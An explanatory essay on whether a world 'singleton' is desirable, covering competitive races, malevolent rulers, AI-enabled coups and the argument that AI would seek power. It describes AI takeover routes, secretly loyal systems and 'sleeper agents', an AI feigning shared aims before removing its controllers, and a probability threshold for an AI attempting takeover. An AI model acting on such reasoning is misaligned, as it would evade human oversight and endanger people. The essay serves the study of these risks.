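The main argument for wanting a singleton is that competition could wear away things people value. If several independent powers remain at the top and nothing restrains them, the ones that compete best gain ground, and the others copy them or disappear. The traits that help them compete need not be ones people value. Only an agency above the competitors can reliably stop this process, which gives people who care about what would be lost a reason to want a singleton, provided it is a good one.

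Competition has already led people to an outcome they might not have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Farming feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future can still be good. Farming eventually led to medicine and literacy, but this took thousands of years, and the people who lost their land did not benefit.

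### Why each rival's sensible choice harms all

Suppose two powers, A and B, can each race to build dangerous weapons or hold back. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff followed by B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced. This happens even if neither is aggressive or stupid. Both lose out even if they never fight, because arms races are expensive in peacetime too.

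An agency above both powers could change the payoffs by fining either one for racing. With a fine of 2 points, racing would bring 2 points instead of 4 against a rival that held back, and 0 instead of 2 against a rival that raced, so holding back would be better in both cases. Any fine of more than 1 point would have the same effect. But the agency would have to detect racing and collect the fine from either power, which is difficult unless it is stronger than both.

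Bostrom lists four problems that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve: arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, evolution towards a world without anything worth having, and extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive lead. A group with such a lead might keep everything for itself, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could share the gains more equally.

### The race to settle space

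Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how colonists spread between the stars when nobody can enforce property rights ahead of them. Spacecraft, which he calls seeds, land at places with resources, such as stars, and the first to reach a place gets it. Each seed grows into a colony that launches more seeds.

Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony founds *N*/*A* new ones on average. If it launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, it founds ten. Some of its descendants could give up part of this growth to move faster, perhaps by launching sooner with fewer seeds or by flying at a speed that destroys more of them. They would still multiply, and they would pull ahead of the others. Colonies at the front would keep speeding up until *N*/*A* fell to 1. Any group that went faster than that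 would die out. Each colony at the front therefore founds one successor on average, having given up the rest of its potential growth for speed.

A small difference in behaviour is enough to give one group first choice of the stars. Suppose two groups travel in hops of 10 light years at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. The hasty group stays at each star for 15 years before launching again. The leisurely group stays for 20, because it spends five years on music, gardens and other things it enjoys. Each hop therefore takes the hasty group 35 years and the leisurely group 40, so after 1,000 light years the hasty group is 500 years ahead.

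Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a "wildfire" that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and his paper does not argue for a world government. He assumed that nobody could enforce property rights at the frontier, and left property rights and other kinds of coordination for later work. Bostrom goes further than Hanson did when he cites the model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the behaviour of settlers at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

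Like the drift of a singleton's values, the result depends on how many times colonies reproduce. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, while long-range colonisation would involve only a few. If a trait gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage per generation, that advantage compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations but only 3 per cent over three.

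### Minds that lose to leaner ones

Competition could also change the competitors. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines that some people upload their minds to computers and make many copies. Engineers then learn to split minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that can rent a better arithmetic module whenever it needs one has little reason to keep its own. It might go on to rent language skills, and then an executive module to run its life. Uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves might enjoy it, but they would be less efficient and would lose ground. Eventually, society could be immensely productive but have nobody conscious in it to benefit.

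In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing but work. People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and sport because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom sees no guarantee that these tastes will stay useful.

Richer minds might survive. Modules may work well only alongside others that developed with them, so something like a human mind could be the most efficient combination. Play and art might also last as a way of showing off, as a peacock's tail advertises its health. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. Minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, auditors might inspect a mind directly, and some displays are worthless in themselves, such as destroying wealth in public to show that one can afford it. He thinks there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to the bleak outcomes by default, and he argues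 against the confidence that evolution will keep producing better things.

Copying also threatens incomes. Average income has risen for two centuries because output has grown faster than population, and people reproduce slowly. But anyone with the hardware could copy a digital worker, skills included, almost instantly. Suppose such a worker earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Whoever makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition among the copies pushes the wage down to about $1 an hour, just enough to keep each one running.

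Economic growth would not prevent this. If output doubled every year and the number of digital minds doubled every month, output per mind would fall to 1/2,048 of its original level within a year. Expanding into space would not prevent it either. A civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would control eight times as much space after 200 years as after 100. Over the same century, a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. Bostrom infers that a guaranteed minimum income for uploads would quickly go bankrupt unless someone also limited copying.

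Low incomes need not make the workers miserable. Assadi notes that selection for better workers could produce more joy in work or more fear of underperforming. But selection would favour joy only if joyful workers were more productive.

### Changing what is rewarded

Bostrom concludes that preventing lean, single-minded competitors from appearing would not work by itself. Even if every copy were perfect, learning and enhancement could change a mind in ways nobody foresaw. Some people alive today would also happily make as many copies of themselves as they could. He proposes instead to change what society rewards, for example by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising richer ones. Lean minds could still do useful work, as long as they did not take over the resources that richer minds need.

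A simple calculation shows why Bostrom thinks the policy has to be global. If lean minds and richer minds start with equal wealth, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent and 2 per cent a year respectively, the lean minds will have about 17,000 times as much after 1,000 years. A tax that cut their growth by one percentage point would keep the groups level. But if one country imposed this tax and its neighbour did not, the neighbour would outgrow it in the same way, and selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom argues that only a singleton can escape this, because it has no competitors at a higher level. He adds that countries might abandon such policies long before they were overtaken, because they foresaw it.

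People who value rich lives could also pay for them voluntarily, without a tax. Bostrom gives three reasons this might not be enough. Stronger minds might steal from them or persuade governments to write unfair laws. Their values, or their descendants', might change. And if a million people want rich lives to exist in the distant future, each can leave the expense to the others, so nobody pays.

Bostrom also considers a war for resources in which some of the richer minds join the winning side and obtain permanent guarantees of safety. An alliance able to enforce such guarantees would itself be a kind of singleton, and he would prefer to set one up without the war.

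### Gardeners and nannies

The best-known popular version of the argument is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which names uncoordinated competition after an ancient god. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises the reasoning, whoever sacrifices some other value for power becomes more likely to win, so every chance to make that trade threatens the value. Alexander proposes to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and Carlsmith identifies this Gardener with Bostrom's singleton. Alexander admits that perfect coordination risks producing a Stalin, and Carlsmith thinks Alexander accepts much of that risk.

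Carlsmith also questions how uncompetitive goodness is. Honest people find it easier to make deals, and companies today usually have to please customers and attract workers. As long as the powerful need other people's cooperation, treating them well can be an advantage. The argument for a Gardener is therefore strongest if machines can replace workers, soldiers and customers.

Others reach a similar conclusion because of the danger of new weapons. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 for a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, because technology is giving small groups destructive powers that states cannot police. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, that would watch the whole world and hold back dangerous technologies, delaying the singularity until people understood it better. Its role would be temporary,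 which makes the proposal less drastic, but people would have to trust it to give up power.

In Nautilus, Torres also concludes from evolutionary biology and the theory of international relations that colonising the universe might raise the probability of human annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, rejects this "Hobbesian picture", in which powers without a common ruler live in constant fear of war. It warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. If colonies had little reason or ability to attack one another, one argument for putting a ruler above them would disappear.

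### Rivalry as a corrective

Rivalry also exposes mistakes and helps to correct them. Bostrom points out that a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Its people may leave, or demand reform after seeing how their neighbours live, and ideas from abroad may gradually reach it. Until 1989, Germans could compare two economic systems across one border, but people under a single world regime would have no other system to compare with their own.

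The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a global totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Hanson, who developed the best-known model of unrestrained competition in space, also criticizes the usual remedy, world government. Assadi reports his worry that a world government might decay as organisms do when they age, and as legal systems, software and firms also seem to, and that without competitors it might perform worse and worse. Hanson has also argued that national elites are merging into a global elite that could gradually become a kind of world government.

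Bostrom answers that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Regions could try out different schools, taxes and laws, and people could move between them. This would preserve much of the benefit of rivalry but would not correct failures in the singleton itself. If its own courts or security services decayed, no region could outcompete them. Elections might help, but only while the singleton continued to hold them and respect the results. A singleton turning bad is therefore a much greater danger than bad government in a single state.

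### Treaties, defences and slow selection

It is also doubtful that stopping a harmful race requires an agency above the competitors. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s agreed to limit licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. On a larger scale, states have restricted CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government.

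The payoffs in the arms race show when such agreements can hold. Suppose A and B face the same choice repeatedly, each can see what the other did, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A power that breaks the agreement gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Neither power gains overall by breaking it if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another. Fishers expect to meet again next year, but a power that expects a decisive strategic advantage may think its rival will never be able to punish it.

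Technology could help enforce a treaty. Assadi suggests that states might deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce an agreement. But the software in such machines can be secretly rigged. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked honest but accepted fake warheads as real. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A state that used this trick could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. If enforcement became so strong that no party could cheat or leave, the treaty would itself be close to a singleton.

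Strong defences might make both a treaty and a world government unnecessary. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a version of this idea for the future, in which a group could compete as hard as anyone at first, then pursue what it values once it was safe from its rivals. This requires territory the group can defend with few resources, and values that survive the long period of competition.

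Assadi combines these possibilities in a rough calculation. If only a world government, strong coordination between powers or strong defences could prevent an evolutionary future, the probability of that future is at least the chance that all three fail to appear. Someone who gave each a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it had failed, would get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to be about 80 per cent confident in each. The calculation shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, but it assumes that nothing else could prevent it. It also leaves open whether the resulting future would be bad.

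Selection may also be too slow to matter soon. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, yet those countries have not disappeared. He suspects the present is unusual because people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to take over. If growth and invention slow, competition could become more effective again.

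Selection could act much faster among digital minds, which can be copied. A group with a 1 per cent advantage per generation doubles in size relative to its rivals in about 70 generations. That takes 1,750 years with human generations of 25 years, but about 16 months with software that reproduces every week. Slow selection is therefore a good reason not to hurry into a world government now, but it will be a much weaker reason once digital minds can reproduce freely.

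### Whether many aligned AIs would be enough

There might be a case for a singleton even if every AI did what its owners wanted. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) argues that aligning individual systems may not be enough, because some processes continue whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant, for instance, keeps going if one person wanders off, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

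In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and the companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another until they can operate without anyone outside their network. Workers get generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are not acting in humans' long-term interest, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

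Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while strict countries relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure to produce remains.

These stories do not quite show that aligned AIs would leave no room for humans, because the companies' real goals in them turn out not to match human interests. Those goals come from training that rewarded productive business practices. An AI that faithfully served its shareholders would presumably not use up the air they breathe.

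But AIs loyal to separate owners can produce a bad result for all of them. Suppose each of 100 companies can adopt a process that gives its owners 1 point and takes 0.05 points from the owners of every company, including its own. Adopting the process gains a company's owners 0.95 points whatever the other companies do, so a perfectly loyal AI might recommend it to every company. If all 100 adopt it, each group of owners gains 1 point and loses 5, a net loss of 4.

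Loyal AIs could also explain the problem to their owners and help them agree on a ban. Much depends on whether AIs with different owners can make agreements that hold. Some futurists expect this to be easy, because AIs could show one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if future systems resemble today's, they may find their own code about as hard to read and change as people find their brains. An agreement among owners also would not necessarily protect people who own nothing.

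Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans, and reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" through more cooperative arrangements. How much pressure is tolerable in a given industry is still unclear. A singleton could reduce it in every industry at once. However, rules for particular industries might be enough if governments can agree on them while companies still need human customers, workers or permission to operate.

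## Malevolent, self-serving and indifferent singletons

A singleton can be bad for people because its controller wants to harm them, serves only itself, does not care about them, or means well but is mistaken. For example, a singleton might be deciding whether to build a reservoir in a valley where a million people live. A malevolent controller might flood the valley to make the people suffer, even if it had no use for the water. A self-serving one would flood it if the water was worth more to it than the people's work and loyalty. An indifferent one would flood it whenever the water was useful, without considering the people. A well-meaning one might flood it in the false belief that the people would be happier elsewhere.

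A singleton's motive affects what would make it stop harming people. A self-serving singleton stops when the harm no longer benefits it. An indifferent one stops when it has no further use for the things people depend on. A mistaken one may stop when it learns that it was wrong. A malevolent one will continue the harm even at a loss to itself.

| Singleton | Who might control it | What people would suffer | Prospects of recovery |
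|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | A sadistic dictator, or an AI with similar aims | Persecution and cruelty, possibly without end | Poor until the controller dies or loses power |
| Self-serving | A ruling clique, company executives or military officers | Exploitation, and repression of anyone who resists | Better if the rulers need other people, or if milder successors follow |
| Indifferent | An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people | Loss of land, food or life as a side effect | None if everyone dies, and otherwise poor |
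| Mistaken | Zealous reformers, or an AI with a false idea of what is good for people | Life under someone else's error | Good if the controller can learn, poor if it has locked in its aims |

Some controllers fall between these categories. An AI that kills people because they might switch it off harms them on purpose, as a self-serving ruler would. But if its goal has nothing to do with people and it gains nothing from their suffering, it is closer to an indifferent controller.

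### Why malevolence may be rarer and worse

A malevolent AI would need a goal that concerns people and treats their welfare as bad. Most possible goals do not involve people. An AI that cares only about proving theorems or making chips has no reason to want anyone to suffer. It would still be dangerous, because people need very specific conditions to flourish and most goals a powerful AI might have would be bad for them, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?*

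Much of the trouble humans cause does not come from malevolence either. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want more work on keeping cruel people out of power, but accept that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate.

A malevolent controller could be worse than an indifferent one. Suppose a controller values an outcome at *G* + *wH*, where *G* is how well its other goals are met, *H* is human welfare and *w* is the weight it gives *H*. For an indifferent controller, *w* is zero, so it does only as much harm as its other goals require. If *w* is −0.1, the controller will give up one unit of *G* to cause more than ten units of harm. It could keep turning extra wealth into extra suffering, so economic growth would make matters worse. It would also have a reason to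 keep its victims alive.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarian rule might be worse than extinction. Not everyone will agree, since it depends on how one compares misery with not existing. But anyone who does agree may have reason to worry more about a malevolent singleton than an indifferent one, even though the malevolent one is less likely. If an indifferent singleton were 50 times as likely as a malevolent one, and the malevolent one were 100 times as bad, the malevolent one would account for twice as much expected harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

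An AI could also become malevolent without a malevolent maker. Althaus and Baumann reason that psychopathy and sadism probably evolved in some people because these traits were sometimes useful. Training that makes AIs compete with one another might favour similar behaviour for the same reason.

### Cruel people in power

Althaus and Baumann use "malevolence" to mean very high levels of at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance with a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in causing pain. The traits tend to occur together and are partly heritable, and mild forms are common. Sadism most clearly makes harm an end in itself, whereas a ruler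 who was only Machiavellian would run a self-serving singleton.

Althaus and Baumann use Hitler as one of their examples. After men tried to kill him in 1944, he had their executions filmed, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann find similar cruelty in Stalin and Mao, who gave detailed instructions for torture.

Such people may reach power partly because they want it more than others do. They also have an advantage during revolutions and other periods of lawlessness, when those willing to betray or murder rivals are likely to defeat those who are not. They can be hard to recognise. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths who have committed crimes or needed treatment, but the most dangerous ones may have enough self-control to avoid both. Political leaders can misjudge them too. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been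 wrong to trust Hitler, but he did not think his own trust in Stalin was misplaced.

Studies of ordinary organisations give only weak support to the idea that dark traits lead to power. In a meta-analysis of 92 studies, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders (Medical Xpress, 2018). In their abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, they describe the link as weakly positive for men and largely absent for women, and write that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". Another meta-analysis, *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were no more effective in the role. Their extraversion could explain why they rose.

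A small advantage could still matter at the top if it applied at every promotion. If 1 per cent of people had a dangerous personality that doubled their chance of winning each promotion, they would make up about 2 per cent of those who won one promotion, but about 24 per cent of those who won five in a row. Whether the advantage compounds like this is unknown. Studies of managers may also reveal little about dictators, who can abolish the courts, auditors and competitors that constrain companies.

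The historical evidence also has weaknesses. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, that power itself may corrupt, and that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personality. They reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. This is good evidence that the leader makes a difference in an autocracy, though both men also ruled in calmer times.

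Their worst case is a Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superhuman AI and the ability to upload his mind to a computer. He might rule the world indefinitely, with nobody left to restrain him. Past tyrants could not do this because they grew old and depended on other people.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines what would happen if rulers no longer depended on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to produce. Their ability to refuse spreads power through society. If AI and robots could do all these jobs, one person or a small group might be able to take over a country, even an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

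Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The probability that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If machines replace the soldiers and only ten people need to know, the probability rises to about 90 per cent.

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. One is for leaders to replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. This need not begin as a plot. In one scenario, a government rushes to buy military robots because of tension with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will follow an illegal order.

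Another way is to build AI systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to someone else. The head of an AI company who had replaced most staff with obedient AI might order it to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems could pass it on to their successors, including some that the armed forces later bought. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents" that hide their real aims until they can act on them. The plan would be easiest to carry out if the company were so far ahead that no outside inspector could understand its systems.

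The third way is for a few people to keep the most capable AI to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. If only a handful of executives or officials could use them, they might have more skilled labour for strategy, persuasion and weapons research than the rest of the world. They might not have to defeat a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out.

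The three ways can reinforce one another. For example, someone with exclusive access to a powerful system could use it to build hidden loyalties into other systems.

A coup in one country does not by itself create a singleton, but it could lead to one if that country was far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others. In 2008 Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could monopolise a breakthrough for long enough to reshape world politics, and he expected a world government to begin democratically or not at all. His argument is a reason to expect that a coup would usually leave a multipolar world. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a coup could succeed, because a short lead at home might be enough.

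Most people who seized power this way would probably be self-serving rather than sadistic, but a ruler with a loyal machine workforce would not need to treat other people well. Forethought points out that the ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup. The ruler might be generous anyway, but the rest of the population could do little if the ruler stopped being generous.

The plotters might also lose power to their own AI. If it only pretended to share their aims, it could help them take over and then remove them, turning a self-serving singleton into an indifferent one.

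### The problem of succession

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, by Caplan's count, but did not last long. Hitler's regime fell after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin's death, and China became much less repressive after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

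Caplan thinks it was largely luck that totalitarian rule ended in Germany, the Soviet Union and China. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was very secure even while millions were starving. Reforms began when conditions were comparatively good, and he thinks the regimes softened because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth.

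The leaders changed their minds partly because they could see how people lived elsewhere. Senior officials were especially likely to travel or to read foreign news, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but then it would miss new ideas and fall behind its rivals. A world state would not face this choice because it would have no neighbours. Caplan adds that a few large totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could also be stable, because none would make the others look bad.

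Caplan thought better surveillance would not help a tyrant much, because the later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics within the party, who might one day lead it. He feared that brain scans or genetic screening could keep such people out, or that longer lifespans could let one leader rule for centuries.

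AI might protect a ruler's regime from disloyal subordinates and from successors who doubt it. Machine police and officials would not lose faith after a trip abroad or refuse to fire on a crowd, provided they really were loyal. An AI trained to carry out the ruler's wishes could also take over when the ruler died, in place of a human successor.

Suppose each change of leader has a 20 per cent chance of bringing in a reformer. After ten changes, which take 250 years if each ruler lasts 25, the chance of at least one reformer is about 89 per cent. If loyal AI cut the chance to 0.1 per cent per change, it would take about 17,000 years for a reformer to become more likely than not.

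Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. He calls his estimate guesswork, and wrote in a 2008 Econlib blog post that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. However, he was not considering rulers with machine armies, and the 250-fold gap between his 0.1 and 25 per cent figures shows how much protection he expected from rival states.

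Technology can also weaken tyrants. Caplan notes that photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc to organise. Drugs or genetic engineering might also make tyranny gentler, if they produced people who wanted to obey. Such people might suffer little, but they would have lost the ability to object.

### Sincere mistakes

Caplan finds it hard to doubt that most founders of totalitarian movements were sincere. They believed that the world was terribly wrong and that people had to change. But few people want to change radically, so the rulers threatened them, and had to carry out the threats on a massive scale to be believed. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to transform the Chinese economy, caused a famine that killed about 30 million people.

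Dictatorships are bad at noticing such errors because reporting a disaster can look like disloyalty. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. An AI adviser that didn't fear punishment might be more honest, unless it was repeatedly retrained until it gave the answers the ruler wanted.

A mistaken regime can also become a self-serving one. Its founders may believe in their cause, but Caplan observes that over time leaders care more about keeping control, and many people join the party for the benefits. Motives can also be mixed from the beginning. In Mao's China, Caplan emphasises the attempt to remake human nature, while Althaus and Baumann emphasise Mao's cruelty, and both could be right.

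Caplan's argument is also a warning to people who want a singleton as protection against other dangers. He thinks exaggerated fears of catastrophe could justify a world government that later turned totalitarian. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But people have to judge the danger before they know how serious it is, and a singleton set up by mistake might be hard to dissolve.

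### Why an AI might seek power

An AI could take over the world without wishing anyone harm. The usual argument is that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI cannot make coffee or cure diseases if it is switched off, and more energy and computing power would help with many tasks. AIs with very different goals would therefore have similar reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing their goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

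In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes that the argument needs two more premises to reach a catastrophe. The first is that developers would find it hard to be sure, before releasing an AI, that they had trained the tendency to seek power out of it. The second is that an AI with superhuman abilities that wanted power would be a serious danger to humanity. Other philosophers have questioned the argument's starting point. Gallow doubts that power is useful for most goals, and Thorstad argues that earlier mathematical results do not support strong conclusions about catastrophe.

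Tarsney models an agent that chooses between positions. Each position lets the agent bring about a range of "lotteries", or sets of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and a wider range means more power. Because the agent's goals are unknown, Tarsney draws them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He shows that if one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

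Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which make the result less clear. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of any one to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers A, which guarantees a perfect outcome, whereas B gives it an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having prefers B, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Neither position is simply more powerful. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose.

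The argument is strongest when absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could be certain of getting the outcome it most wanted, so no position would be better for it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. In a multipolar world where no agent can get close to absolute power, seeking power is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants, so the argument has much less predictive power. An AI is therefore more likely to try to form a singleton if it has a realistic chance of success.

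The chance of success an AI would need before attempting a takeover depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose it values absolute power at 1, failure at 0 and continued cooperation with people at *v*. It will attempt a takeover only if its probability of success is greater than *v*. An AI that gets 20 per cent of what it wants by cooperating will try if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, while one that gets 95 per cent will hold back unless it is almost sure to win.

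Tarsney qualifies his support for the argument in other ways. Developers train AIs rather than picking their goals at random, so real systems might avoid power or use it well. One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not claim to show that advanced AI will be catastrophic, and he is unsure how much weight the wider argument deserves.

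### Misalignment or misuse

Aligning an AI with what people want might keep it from pursuing the wrong goals and taking power for itself. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an aligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity would give that power to whoever directed it. Developers therefore seem to face a dilemma between risking a takeover by an AI and risking a takeover by people using one.

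The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects to the first half of the dilemma, arguing that moderate power may serve an AI's goals as well as extreme power, and that more direct methods may work better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" is a limited goal, but "maximise pleasure" has no limits in time or space, so more resources always help. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. An AI could also gather power while using more direct methods, much as people who need water to survive also look after their health in other ways.

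Another objection is that an AI may act on a collection of habits learned in training, without pursuing any one goal consistently, and so might seek power less relentlessly. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect any AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work to be able to plan, and an AI that plans can work out that power is useful. An AI could also learn to seek power as a habit because doing so brought success in training. These replies show that takeover is a serious possibility, though not that it is likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves conclude that some misaligned systems, such as those with limited goals, might pose a comparatively low risk.

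The second half of the dilemma, that alignment leads to misuse, depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If it serves one company or government, nothing in its goals protects anyone else. But alignment does not have to lead to misuse, because an AI could instead give weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, which would leave no excluded group for it to harm on its controllers' behalf.

In practice, however, the same methods that align an AI with everybody can later align it with a particular person or group. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding the answers they prefer, and a small amount of further training can undo much of this. Whoever controls the training, legitimately or through theft, can change the AI's goals, and a dictator could force its developers to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma: many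 current methods probably reduce the risk of a takeover by AI but increase the risk of one by people.

They hope to reduce both risks with inclusive goals, systems that are harder to manipulate, outside controls on AI and, above all, good governance. But making an AI harder to manipulate can also make it harder to correct. A usurper may be able to change its goals if its makers can, but if nobody can, any mistakes its makers made will remain.

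Many governance measures reduce both the risk of AI with harmful goals and the risk of people using AI to seize power. Developers who are not racing one another have more time to check what goals their systems have and who can redirect them, and outside assessors can look for both problems. But governments would have to enforce most of these measures, and heads of state are among the people Forethought considers most likely to attempt a coup.

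## Whether a powerful AI would leave humans alive

Suppose an AI has taken control of the world and cares little or nothing about human welfare. It might kill everyone, move people out of its way into shelters or computers, or leave them part of the Earth. Those who expect it to leave humans alone often argue that humans need very little of an enormous universe. Those who expect it to kill everyone reply that it would not give up even a little for something it does not want. The dispute depends on whether the AI would want humans around even slightly, and on what it would have to give up to keep them.

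### The price of Earth's sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere). To keep life on Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the planet. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so it intercepts *r*²/(4*d*²) of the Sun's output. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million km, so this fraction is roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion.

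A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, conclude from this that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone even if nobody had aligned them.

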